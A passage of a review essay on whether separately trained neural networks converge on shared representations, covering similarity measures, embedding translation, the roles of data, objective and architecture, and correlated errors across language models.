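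Real captions do not match pictures one to one. Suppose robins make up 3 per cent of events and occur with snow no more often than chance, and that writers use "bird" for both robins and penguins. The image learner learns a PMI with snow of 2.08 for penguins and 0 for robins. The text learner learns a single value for "bird", 1.01, and more text of the same kind will never separate the two. Some sentences, such as Huh and colleagues' example "I believe in the freedom of speech", have no matching picture. Huh and colleagues accept that the proof fails in such cases and suggest a weaker version, in which the information shared by the two kinds of input, along with each model's capacity, limits how similar the representations can become.

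The proof also requires both learners to sample the same events with the same frequencies, because PMI depends on how often events occur in the training data. If one trains on holiday photographs and the other on legal documents, their PMI tables will differ even if every picture has a perfect caption. The proof therefore shows convergence only for networks whose data are complete records of the same events in different forms, which is close to saying that the data determine the representation.

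The objective matters even in a world like this. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, compare two contrastive learners that train on the same simplified data with different loss functions. With enough data, one recovers the true squared distances $D$, while the other approaches

$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

where $t$ is a constant that sets how strongly similar items go together in the data. With $t=0.5$, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Their order is unchanged, so every input keeps the same nearest neighbours. But the largest is now 2.2 times the smallest instead of 4 times. Two learners can thus extract the same relations from the same data and still disagree about distances.

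Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours in real photographs. They computed how often colours occur together in the CIFAR-10 images and used this to arrange the colours in space. The arrangement roughly matched the one that language models learn for colour words, and both resembled how people perceive colours. Colour is a favourable case, though, because basic colour words correspond fairly closely to what a camera records.

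### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets. They grouped the models by performance on a benchmark of many visual tasks, then computed mutual nearest-neighbour scores on Places-365, a collection of photographs of scenes. The models in the strongest groups were more similar to one another than those in the weakest. This fits the hypothesis, but strong models also tend to be large and trained on large image collections, which may have much the same content. A survey of existing models cannot separate these explanations.

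In the more striking test, Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models. They gave the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, then measured how much each picture's ten nearest neighbours overlapped with its caption's. The overlap rose roughly linearly with the language model's ability to predict text. Language models whose representations were closer to those of DINOv2, a vision model, also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. CLIP had the highest overlap, as one would expect of a vision model trained on captions, and its overlap fell after further training on ImageNet labels.

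But the highest score was only about 0.16. On average, 1.6 of a picture's ten nearest pictures matched its caption's ten nearest captions. Unrelated representations would share about 0.1 neighbours, so the models are clearly related, but most of their neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 is noise or a sign of major differences. Brief captions explain some of it. When the researchers had a language model shorten very detailed picture descriptions to various lengths, similarity was higher for the longer versions.

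### Translating between text embeddings without a dictionary

Networks that all read text should be more likely to converge, since they receive the same kind of information. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with text encoders, which turn a passage into a single vector, or embedding, so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. The paper proposes a "strong" version of the platonic hypothesis for networks that share an objective and a modality but differ in data and architecture. Under this hypothesis, the networks are so alike that a program can learn to translate one's vectors into another's without ever seeing the same passage encoded by both.

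Their program, vec2vec, receives a million vectors from each of two encoders, computed from different passages. Small networks map the vectors of both encoders into a common space and from there into either encoder's own space. Training combines several requirements:

- A translated vector must look like a genuine one to another network, which is trying to tell them apart.
- A vector translated to the other space and back must return to where it started.
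- The dot products between passages must stay about the same after translation.

Nothing tells the program which vector belongs with which, so it has to rely on the shapes of the two clouds of points.

Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec on texts encoded by both models. They translated each text's vector from one model's space into the other's and checked whether the nearest candidate there was the same text's vector. There were 8,192 candidates for Wikipedia passages and medical records, and 800 for tweets. They had trained the translators only on a set of search questions and Wikipedia answers.

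| Translation | Underlying models | Right without translation, Wikipedia | Right after translation, Wikipedia | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | BERT to BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | RoBERTa to T5 | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTE to GTR | BERT to T5 | 0% | 91% | 95% | 12% |
| GTR to E5 | T5 to BERT | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |

The result for GTE and Stella is weak evidence of convergence. Their vectors match without any translation, most likely because both encoders started from the same trained BERT model. If they had trained from separate random weights, their coordinate systems would be unrelated and the vectors would not match. The pairs with different underlying models are a better test of convergence, and their results on Wikipedia text are convincing.

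Translation is less accurate on medical records, either because the encoders organise medical text differently or because the translator did not learn enough about it from Wikipedia. The results do not show which. The method is fragile. Removing any one of its main training requirements cut the accuracy of translation from GTE to GTR from 91 per cent to zero, and Jha and colleagues had to keep the best of several training runs. It also needs many examples. Training on 10,000 GTE vectors instead of a million gave an accuracy of 1 per cent, while 50,000 gave 81 per cent.

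The encoders also differ less than "different data and architectures" suggests. BERT, RoBERTa and T5 are all transformers. Jha and colleagues list the encoders' sizes, underlying models and years of release, but not how much training text they have in common. They could share a lot, since many English corpora draw on Common Crawl and Wikipedia. The experiment shows that separately trained text encoders can have nearly the same structure, but not that they would if their corpora had nothing in common.

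Translation worked less well with the text vectors of CLIP, which was trained to match captions with images. Depending on the other encoder, accuracy ranged from 0 to 35 per cent for translation into CLIP's space and from 0 to 72 per cent for translation out of it. CLIP's training objective and data both differ from those of the other encoders, so either could be the cause.

### Shared neighbours without shared geometry

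Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of Wikipedia pictures and captions on 204 pairs of models, correcting every score for chance by shuffling the inputs. They then calculated how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language models' ability. For CKA, the correction lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85.

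Gröger and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent global convergence came from larger models being wider and deeper. A variant of CKA that gives weight only to nearby points showed no similarity after correction. Better models therefore agree more on which pictures or captions are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the platonic one, since having the same geometry implies having the same neighbours but not the reverse.

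A correlation of 0.45 is still consistent with some global convergence, and Shi and colleagues argue that the correction may have hidden more of it. The chance level of CKA varies by layer and is high for layers whose activity spreads over many directions. Gröger and colleagues compare the highest score across all pairs of layers with the highest score across all pairs when the inputs are shuffled. A single layer with a high chance level can therefore raise the threshold for the whole model, even if a different layer gave the best real score.

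Suppose the best layer of a small language model has a CKA of 0.40 with some vision model, and the threshold is 0.10. The corrected score is (0.40 − 0.10)/0.90, or 0.33. A larger model's best layer scores 0.50, but another of its layers raises the threshold to 0.30, so the corrected score is 0.20/0.70, or 0.29. The larger model then seems less similar to the vision model than the small one. If the threshold calculated from the larger model's best layer alone were 0.10, that layer's corrected score would be 0.44.

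Shi and colleagues report a reversal of this kind in the first LLaMA family, where the correction changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose a middle or final layer in advance, the correction did not change the trend's sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. A trend within one family rests on only a few models, so their finding is a good reason to doubt the negative result but not strong evidence for a positive one.

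### A gallery of 15 million

The neighbour score may overstate how well the models agree. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a set of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours may not be very near. For a photograph of a car, both models might choose the only other car because there is nothing closer. In a larger collection, the vision model might reasonably choose a car seen from the same angle while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car, and their choices would no longer match.

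Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pictures and captions as queries and enlarged the gallery, the collection from which each query's neighbours are drawn. With DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion weights, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 in the original gallery to 0.008 in a gallery of 15 million pictures and captions. The score for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

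A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level of 10 in 15 million. The larger gallery also makes the test stricter, because the ten nearest neighbours are about 1 per cent of a gallery of 1,024 but only 0.00007 per cent of a gallery of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1 per cent in every gallery, the score stayed about the same. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute at least part of the drop to the change of scale.

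Pairs of models with the same modality passed the stricter test, so its strictness doesn't explain the whole result. Koepke and colleagues compared OpenLLaMA with a larger version of itself, for example, and DINOv2 with CLIP's image network. Such pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in galleries of 1 million and 15 million. Fine agreement is evidently possible, but a vision model and a language model do not reach it. Two networks with the same representation would agree at every scale. The agreement between vision and language models at the 1 per cent level shows that they group things into similar broad categories.

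The "local" neighbourhoods used for Gröger and colleagues' findings were the nearest 1 per cent of 1,024 items, so they too may reflect broad categories more than fine detail.

Longer captions do not close the gap between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues had the language model Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. They then ranked all pairs of pictures by distance within each model and calculated how closely two models' rankings agreed. Two versions of the same vision model reached a correlation of about 0.95, and DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 reached 0.82. Pairs of one vision model and one language model reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the level for pairs of vision models, and scores stopped rising once captions were 100 to 250 words long. With CKA, a measure that depends mostly on the few directions in which the inputs vary most, the vision-language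 pairs reached 83 to 92 per cent. The low scores in the original test thus reflect real differences in organisation as well as missing detail in the captions.

Similarity also does not keep rising steadily as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, including many newer and stronger than those of 2024. When they measured language ability by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the newer models' similarity to the vision model DINOv2 fell below the older models' trend and levelled off. When they used two measures closer to plain text prediction, the old trend partly continued. DINOv2 could have been the limiting factor, although all four sizes of it gave the same result.

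### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

Gröger et al.'s result could mean that models agree locally but not globally, or that they agree on relations but not distances. You et al. distinguished between these possibilities by counting the links that two minimum spanning trees share, a global measure that ignores distances.

On the same 1,024 pictures and captions, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. Pairs with higher tree scores also tended to have higher neighbour scores (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. conclude that relations converge globally as well as locally.

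They then required the distances to agree too. Each shared link counted in proportion to how close its lengths were in the two models:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\left|\log \tilde{D}_X-\log \tilde{D}_Y\right|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{D}_X$ and $\tilde{D}_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models, rescaled to make the models comparable, and $\tau$ sets the tolerance for differences between them. A link with equal lengths gets full weight. The middle column below gives the weight of a link that is 10 per cent longer in one model than in the other, and the last two columns give the share of the original score that remained.

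| $\tau$ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as the tolerance shrinks, so the steep decline alone is not very informative. A weight of 0.856 at $\tau=1$ corresponds to a difference of about 17 per cent, which suggests that the distances disagree, but not wildly. The advantage of larger models also shrank as the tolerance tightened, which is more informative. Larger models agree better on which items belong together, but it is much less clear that they agree better on how far apart items are. You et al. found the same pattern with videos and text.

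The evidence for global agreement is weaker than the evidence against exact distances. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues prove that these links make up at least half of the tree. In the vision and language models they studied, about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared were of this kind. The tree score therefore largely measures the same thing as the neighbour score, which would explain why the two rise and fall together. The remaining links also matched more often than chance predicts, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they match more often in larger models.

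### Shared structure and shared content

Even if two networks had exactly the same structure, it would not follow that they represent the same things, or that they represent reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this objection using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and also when the person mistakes a horse for a dog in bad light. The natural reading seems to be that the state represents dogs and the horse is an error, but the state correlates just as well with "dog, or horse in bad light", and on that reading there was no error. So correlation alone cannot determine which reading is right.

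One common answer is that content depends on function. A state represents dogs if its function in the system is to guide behaviour towards dogs. Some philosophers hold that this function must come from evolution, which would exclude language models. Others, such as Nicholas Shea, hold that it can also come from learning. Landau and Keren argue that either view requires examining what the rest of the network does with a representation, which similarity scores do not measure.

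The colour and digit networks that Smith and colleagues stitched together are an example of this gap. Their structures matched well enough that the combined network made no mistakes, even though one of the originals responded to colour and the other to shape.

Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues' results in support, arguing that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlation. This support is weaker, because the correction for chance tests whether two models are related at all, and two models could pass that test without anyone knowing what either represents.

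Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that networks share a structure across modalities but reject the conclusion that it belongs to a fundamental level of reality. They describe how Schnaus and colleagues matched images to class names without any paired examples and got 51.1 per cent right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent. Koepke and colleagues object that such methods work on small sets of classes but do not scale to realistic collections. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that the shared structure might come from the training algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from the human environments on Earth that produce all the available data. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and if these choices explain the similarity, the networks are converging on a common source of data rather than on the world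 itself.

Landau and Keren allow a weaker reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the statistical structure behind their observations, whatever that structure is. This reading is sufficient for comparing architectures.

### Different architectures, one modality

Most of these criticisms concern comparisons between image and text models, which receive different information. Two language models that read the same passage agree much more closely. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models ranked the distances between captions of ImageNet pictures in the same class, such as two pictures of the same breed of dog. The correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, even across model families. Together with the high neighbour scores in large galleries and the translations between text encoders, this is good evidence that separately trained models of the same modality share much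 of their structure, including fine detail.

Some of that agreement may come from the inputs, since even untrained networks tend to give similar inputs similar representations. A picture and its caption have no pixels or words in common, so a comparison across modalities avoids this problem. Koepke and colleagues' figures for same-modality pairs would be easier to interpret beside figures for untrained networks.

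These re-tests also give little direct evidence about architecture. The 17 vision models used by You et al. were all transformers, and so were the models underlying the text encoders in the translations between BERT, RoBERTa and T5. The 78 vision models used by Huh et al. differed in architecture, but also in data and objectives. The comparison of Pythia and Mamba is still the closest to a clean test. In that comparison, changing the architecture lowered the match between features only slightly more than changing the random seed did.

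Two good language models with different architectures will therefore probably agree closely on which texts are similar, and somewhat less closely on how similar they are. The comparisons in this section don't measure how much of that agreement would remain if the models had trained on unrelated text.

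## Which matters most for similarity: data, objective or architecture?

Released models differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much of their similarity comes from shared data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) compared 64 vision models. Supervised models learn to reproduce human labels, image-text models such as CLIP learn from captions, and self-supervised models such as DINOv2 learn from images alone, for example by giving two views of one photograph similar representations. Only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, no image-text model was trained on ImageNet, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet, was supervised.

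Suppose the image-text models have a similarity score of 0.8 with one another and 0.5 with the supervised models. The difference could come from the objective, or from training on captioned web images instead of ImageNet photographs. Adding fifty more released models would not help if they had the same two combinations of objective and data. Separating the two explanations requires a model trained on ImageNet photographs with the caption objective, or one trained on the web images with labels, and developers have little reason to build either. Models from the same developer may also be similar because one team tends to reuse its own filtered data, code and settings.

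### Changing the overlap in data or labels

Li and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own pairs of networks. They used ResNet-18 (a convolutional image classifier), a small variational autoencoder, and nanoGPT (a small transformer for text). In the first experiment, both networks in a pair had the same architecture, task and training set size, and the researchers varied the share of training examples the two sets had in common from none to all. They kept this share the same within each class, so two CIFAR-10 sets that shared half their images also shared half their cat images. For text, they split a corpus into 80 blocks and assigned blocks to each model. They trained ten pairs with different seeds for each image setting and six for each text setting, then computed CKA on held-out data of the same kind and on unfamiliar data, such as Wikipedia text for a model trained on Shakespeare.

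CKA rose steadily with the share of examples the models had in common, for both classifiers and language models. A few autoencoder results did not fit this pattern, which Li and colleagues attributed to the autoencoder's small capacity.

Even with zero overlap, the training sets in this experiment are similar. Two halves of CIFAR-10 share no images, but both contain the same ten kinds of object in the same proportions, photographed in similar ways. The experiment therefore measures the effect of sharing particular examples. It provides little evidence about two companies that draw on different kinds of sources, because the mix of data never changes.

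A second experiment did change the mixture, by varying how many classes or corpora the two networks shared. At zero overlap, one image network might learn cats and dogs while the other learned ships and trucks. Li and colleagues call the shared portion "task overlap" because they define a task as a type of data that a model learns to process, so predicting Shakespeare and predicting computer code count as two tasks. But the language models' objective was always next-token prediction, so most people would say that only the data had changed.

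CKA again rose with overlap, except that classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and tested on familiar images were more alike when they shared fewer classes. Li and colleagues plotted the representations, found them more spread out at high overlap, and suggest that the larger spread lowered CKA. But CKA ignores overall scale, so this explanation can't be right as it stands, and the exception remains unexplained.

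Researchers trained pairs of networks on identical pictures from ColorShapeDigit800K, their set of coloured shapes and digits, and varied how much the two networks' labels overlapped. At the lowest level of overlap, one network named the shape (8 classes) and the other the digit (10 classes). At the middle level, each named two attributes, one of which they shared, such as shape and digit for one network and shape and colour for the other. At the highest level, both named all three attributes, which makes 800 classes. The networks' similarity, measured by CKA, rose with each increase in overlap.

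The labels became more detailed at each step as well as more alike, and some of the rise in CKA could come from the extra detail. A network that has to tell 800 combinations apart must keep track of shape, digit and colour, while one that only names shapes can discard digit and colour. Comparing two networks that both named only the shape would have separated the two explanations, because their tasks would be identical but not detailed.

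### What the mutual information scores compare

Li and colleagues summarise the three experiments by the mutual information between overlap and CKA. If $\alpha$ is the level of overlap and $S$ is the CKA score, this is

$$I(\alpha;S)=H(\alpha)-H(\alpha\mid S)$$

where $H(\alpha)$ is the uncertainty about the overlap before anyone has looked at the score, and $H(\alpha\mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The result is zero if CKA gives no clue to the overlap.

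| What the pair shared to a varying degree | Mutual information with CKA |
|---|---|
| Training examples | 0.360 |
| Labels, with identical pictures | 0.566 |
| Classes or corpora, so both data and task | 0.747 |

Mutual information measures how reliably the score tracks the overlap, not how far the score moves, so these results don't establish that the task matters more than the data or that both together matter most. Suppose CKA is always 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 at three levels of overlap in one experiment, and always 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in another. The level can be identified perfectly from the score in both, so both have the same mutual information, although the second effect is thirty times as large.

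The figures also come from different experiments. The 0.566 is for ResNet-18 alone, on simple artificial pictures with few levels of overlap. The 0.360 is an equally weighted average of three architectures, so the erratic autoencoder pulls it down. Comparing 0.360 with 0.747 is fairer because both figures come from the same three architectures. This comparison suggests that similarity tracks the kinds of data two models share more closely than the number of identical examples they share.

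These results cannot show whether data or architecture matters more, because Li and colleagues used the same architecture for both networks in every pair to keep the comparison simple. The networks were also small enough to train on a single graphics card, and Li and colleagues make no claim about models of commercial size.

### The same pictures for two architectures

An older experiment varied both labels and architecture, and included pairs of networks trained on the same coarse task, which ColorShapeDigit800K lacked. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made 100,000 pictures, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50, to name seven of the shapes, textures or colours. To compare two networks, they measured how differently each network represented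 the two pictures in every pair, then correlated the two sets of measurements.

Networks trained on the same task were much more alike than networks trained on different tasks, and the choice of architecture or layer had a comparatively small effect. The amount of detail in the labels cannot explain this difference, since all the tasks had seven classes. The data cannot explain much of it either, since the training images came from one pool.

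Hermann and Lampinen also compared untrained networks, which most of the studies in this field do not.

| Pair of networks | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Both trained to name the shape | 0.624 |
| Both untrained | 0.619 |
| Both trained to name the texture | 0.408 |

Two networks trained on shape were no more alike than two networks with random weights, and two trained on texture were considerably less alike. A network trained on one task was also closer to an untrained network than to a network trained on another task. A score of 0.6 on these pictures is therefore not evidence that training made two networks more similar.

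In another version, two attributes predicted the label equally well, so the data did not determine which one to use. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both relied on colour over shape and shape over texture. This order matched how well a simple classifier could read the attributes from an untrained network, so it seems to come from the architecture's inductive bias. Both networks are convolutional, and the experiment does not show whether a transformer would follow the same order.

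### Surveys with three different answers

Surveys of existing vision models cover more architectures, but their conclusions conflict. Ciernik and colleagues computed CKA between pairs of models on each of 23 image datasets, from flowers to medical scans, then used correlation to test whether the pairs that were most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. If three pairs score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on flowers and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on scans, the correlation is 1, even though two of the scores differ.

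The average correlation between datasets was 0.756. It was highest for pairs of self-supervised models and lowest for pairs of one supervised and one image-text model. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the objective is the main influence on this consistency. Whether a network was convolutional or a transformer made no significant difference, although pairs with one of each were slightly less consistent. The training data also seemed to matter little, but Ciernik and colleagues had grouped the models mostly by the size of their training sets. When they looked at models trained on less diverse images, the data did have a noticeable effect.

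Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, reach the opposite view, that architecture family is the "primary predictor" of similarity. They compared convolutional ResNets with six transformers, using CKA and Procrustes distance on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The transformers formed one tight group and the ResNets a looser one, with low similarity between the groups.

Three of the six transformers (CLIP, BLIP and the vision part of LLaVA) came from models that combine images with text, and Ciernik and colleagues found image-text models to be the most alike, whatever their architecture. None of the ResNets came from an image-text model, and some had trained only on CIFAR-10 or not at all. The transformers could therefore have grouped together partly because their objectives and data were similar. A better comparison within the same study is between ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer,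 both of which can classify ImageNet photographs. Their CKA was also low, so architecture probably has an effect, but there are too few models to tell how large it is compared with the effect of the objective.

A third group of studies compares networks with the human brain. In *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2021) tested how well 72 networks predict activity in 16 regions of the visual system, measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow. They found that even the absence of convolution made very little difference to the predictions. The training task had a clear effect, and networks trained on categories or by self-supervision generally did better.

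| Study | Design | What varied | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, first experiment | New pairs; same architecture, task and amount of data | Share of examples in common | CKA | Similarity rises with overlap |
| Li and colleagues, second experiment | New pairs; same architecture | Share of classes or corpora in common | CKA | Similarity mostly rises with overlap |
| Li and colleagues, third experiment | New pairs; same architecture and pictures | Labels | CKA | Similarity rises with overlap |
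| Hermann and Lampinen | New networks; one pool of pictures | Labels; AlexNet or ResNet-50 | Correlation between tables of differences | Labels matter far more than architecture |
| Ciernik and colleagues | Survey of 64 vision models | Objective, data, architecture and size, partly together | Consistency of CKA across 23 datasets | Objective matters most |
| Sirikova and Chan | Survey of a few vision models | Architecture, data and objective, partly together | CKA and Procrustes on CIFAR-10 | Architecture matters most |
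| Conwell and colleagues | Survey of 72 vision models | Architecture and task | Prediction of brain activity | Task matters, architecture hardly |

### Why the answers differ

Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Sirikova and Chan measured how similar two models are, while Ciernik and colleagues measured whether the ranking of model pairs by similarity stays the same when the images change. Both could be right if, for example, transformers are more similar to one another than to ResNets on every dataset. Architecture would then affect how similar models are, but not how consistent that similarity is across datasets.

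The choice of test images also matters more than Sirikova and Chan suggest. They use CIFAR-10 for all their models because, they argue, measures such as CKA depend relatively little on the images. Ciernik and colleagues found that the similarity scores of many pairs of models vary a good deal between datasets, especially scores in the middle of the range. On flowers and other single-subject datasets, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, but on ImageNet many pairs performed well and had dissimilar representations. Images in a broad dataset contain more clues to the right answer, such as the background, so there may be more ways to classify them correctly. Whether good models appear to converge could therefore depend on the dataset used to compare them.

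Predicting brain activity is an easier test to pass than CKA, because the researcher fits a regression that can give extra weight to whatever part of a network resembles the brain and ignore the rest. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. They found that the networks share a set of dimensions, and that these shared dimensions best match the brain. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions barely changed its similarity to the brain. The part of a network that resembles the brain may therefore be small, in which case two architectures could match the brain equally well and still differ in hundreds of other dimensions.

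CKA can also mislead, because it gives the most weight to the directions in which representations vary most, and these need not be the most important ones. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on 32-bit strings that contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and a hard one, which requires comparing bits, as in the task of networks A and B. A network that had learned both features was very similar to one that had learned only the easy feature. Two networks can therefore score high even when one lacks a skill that the other has. *Representation Biases* reports related biases in transformers and convolutional networks and under various optimisers, and finds that features also take up more of a representation when they are common in the training data.

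The choice of models in a survey can change which factor seems to matter most, even when the similarity measure stays the same. Suppose a difference in architecture always lowers similarity by 0.1 and a difference in data lowers it by 0.2. If half of the pairs differ in architecture and half, independently, differ in data, then data explain four times as much of the variation in similarity as architecture does. If only one pair in 25 differs in data, architecture explains 1.6 times as much as data do, although neither effect has changed. Hermann and Lampinen compared tasks with nothing in common and architectures from the same family, which favours finding a larger effect of task. Sirikova and Chan compared convolution with attention, a wider difference in architecture that could have a larger effect.

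Newer work has started to separate these factors in large models. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) independently varied the model, the amount of training and the data across a family of self-supervised models. But all of these models are vision transformers, so they can't be used to compare transformers with convolutional networks.

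For vision models, the objective has the best experimental support as a cause of similarity, because changing only the labels changes the representation a great deal. Data also have a clear effect. These experiments do not establish which effect is stronger, and the only experiment that varied architecture directly compared two fairly similar designs.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

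Nearly all public language models learn to predict the next token, at least at first, so their objectives differ less than those of vision models. Researchers have mostly compared language models by their answers. Wrong answers are more informative than correct ones, because two good models will agree on correct answers whether or not they have anything else in common. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests are systematically correlated, and used the correlations to sort models into a kind of family tree.

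Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 open models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and the answers of 71 open and commercial models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Both sets of questions come from MMLU. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

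On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random errors.

They then fitted a regression to estimate how much each shared attribute adds to agreement when the other listed attributes stay the same. The last row below combines three of the regression's coefficients.

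| Attribute of the pair | Added agreement on errors, Hugging Face | Added agreement on errors, Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

Models of similar size also agreed more on the Hugging Face questions. All the attributes together explained 34 per cent of the variation in agreement there and 61 per cent on Helm.

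"Same base architecture" here means something different from a choice between attention and a fixed-size state. Many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are released base models that outsiders trained a little further. Two adaptations of one Llama model have the same architecture, but they also share pretraining data and starting weights, and the 7.6 points could come from any of these. The company variable has the same problem, since models from one company often share data and post-training. The regression has no variable for training data, so it can't show whether shared text causes the agreement.

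In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the measure adjusts for the models' accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the probabilities the models give each option. A simple correction for chance shows why adjusting for accuracy matters. If two models each get 80 per cent of a four-option test right and are otherwise unrelated, they will both be right on 64 per cent of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on 1.3 per cent, so they will agree on 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their agreement is $(80-65.3)/(100-65.3)$, or 42 per cent, of the way from chance to complete agreement.

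Shared mistakes can inflate the score when one model marks another's work. Suppose a judge approves answers that match its own. It is right on 80 per cent of questions and a weaker model is right on 70 per cent, with both right on 65 per cent and both wrong on 15 per cent. If their wrong answers coincide a third of the time when both are wrong, the judge approves 65 + 5 = 70 per cent of the weaker model's answers, which equals its true accuracy. If they coincide 60 per cent of the time, as on Helm, the judge approves 74 per cent. Kim and colleagues consistently found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company or family.

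Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picks a language model at random to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. About a fifth of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, the figure would have been $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3 per cent. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuited to the job, as the researchers acknowledge, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

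### Agreement that comes from accuracy

Better models may agree more on errors without being more alike, because the mix of questions they get wrong has changed. For example, suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and ten are traps with a wrong option so plausible that every model chooses it. Two weak models answer the same 50 ordinary questions correctly and guess at random on the other 40. On average, they will both be wrong on 32.5 questions (all 10 traps and 22.5 of the guesses) and give the same wrong answer on 17.5 of them, or 54 per cent. Two strong models answer the same 80 ordinary questions correctly and guess on only 10. They will both be wrong on about 15.6 questions and give the same wrong answer on 11.9 of them, or 76 per cent. Both pairs handle traps and guesses in the same way, so the strong models' agreement is higher only because fewer of their errors are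 random.

A mistake in the answer key can also make models look more similar than they are, because two good models will both give the correct answer and the measure will count it as a shared error. Kim and colleagues list a related weakness, which is that such measures treat all wrong answers as equal even though accurate models are more likely to choose those closer to the truth.

Their third dataset has a different version of the problem. They asked 20 models to rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, and correlated the differences. The correlations were high, around 0.65, and highest when both models agreed well with the human ratings. But this method subtracts the same human rating, including its quirks, from both models' ratings. If the human's quirks are as large as each model's own independent errors, two unrelated models will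 have a correlation of 0.5. If the models become more accurate and their own errors halve, the correlation rises to 0.8, because the human's quirks make up more of each difference.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) extends the evidence to forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no events that had since been resolved, and their errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so the models' errors again share a term, the outcome. If half the events happen, two forecasters who know nothing, and whose forecasts scatter independently around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 points, will have errors that correlate at 0.86. The models' correlations are therefore weaker evidence of a common cause than they look. Some forecasts were also close enough to 0 or 1 to suggest that the models had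 read the outcome during training.

Models' errors on MMLU still coincide far more often than chance predicts, and models from the same company agree more than equally accurate models from different companies. Whatever its cause, this agreement makes it less useful to check one model against another. But the rise in agreement as accuracy increases is weak evidence that models are converging internally.

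### Similar answers to open questions

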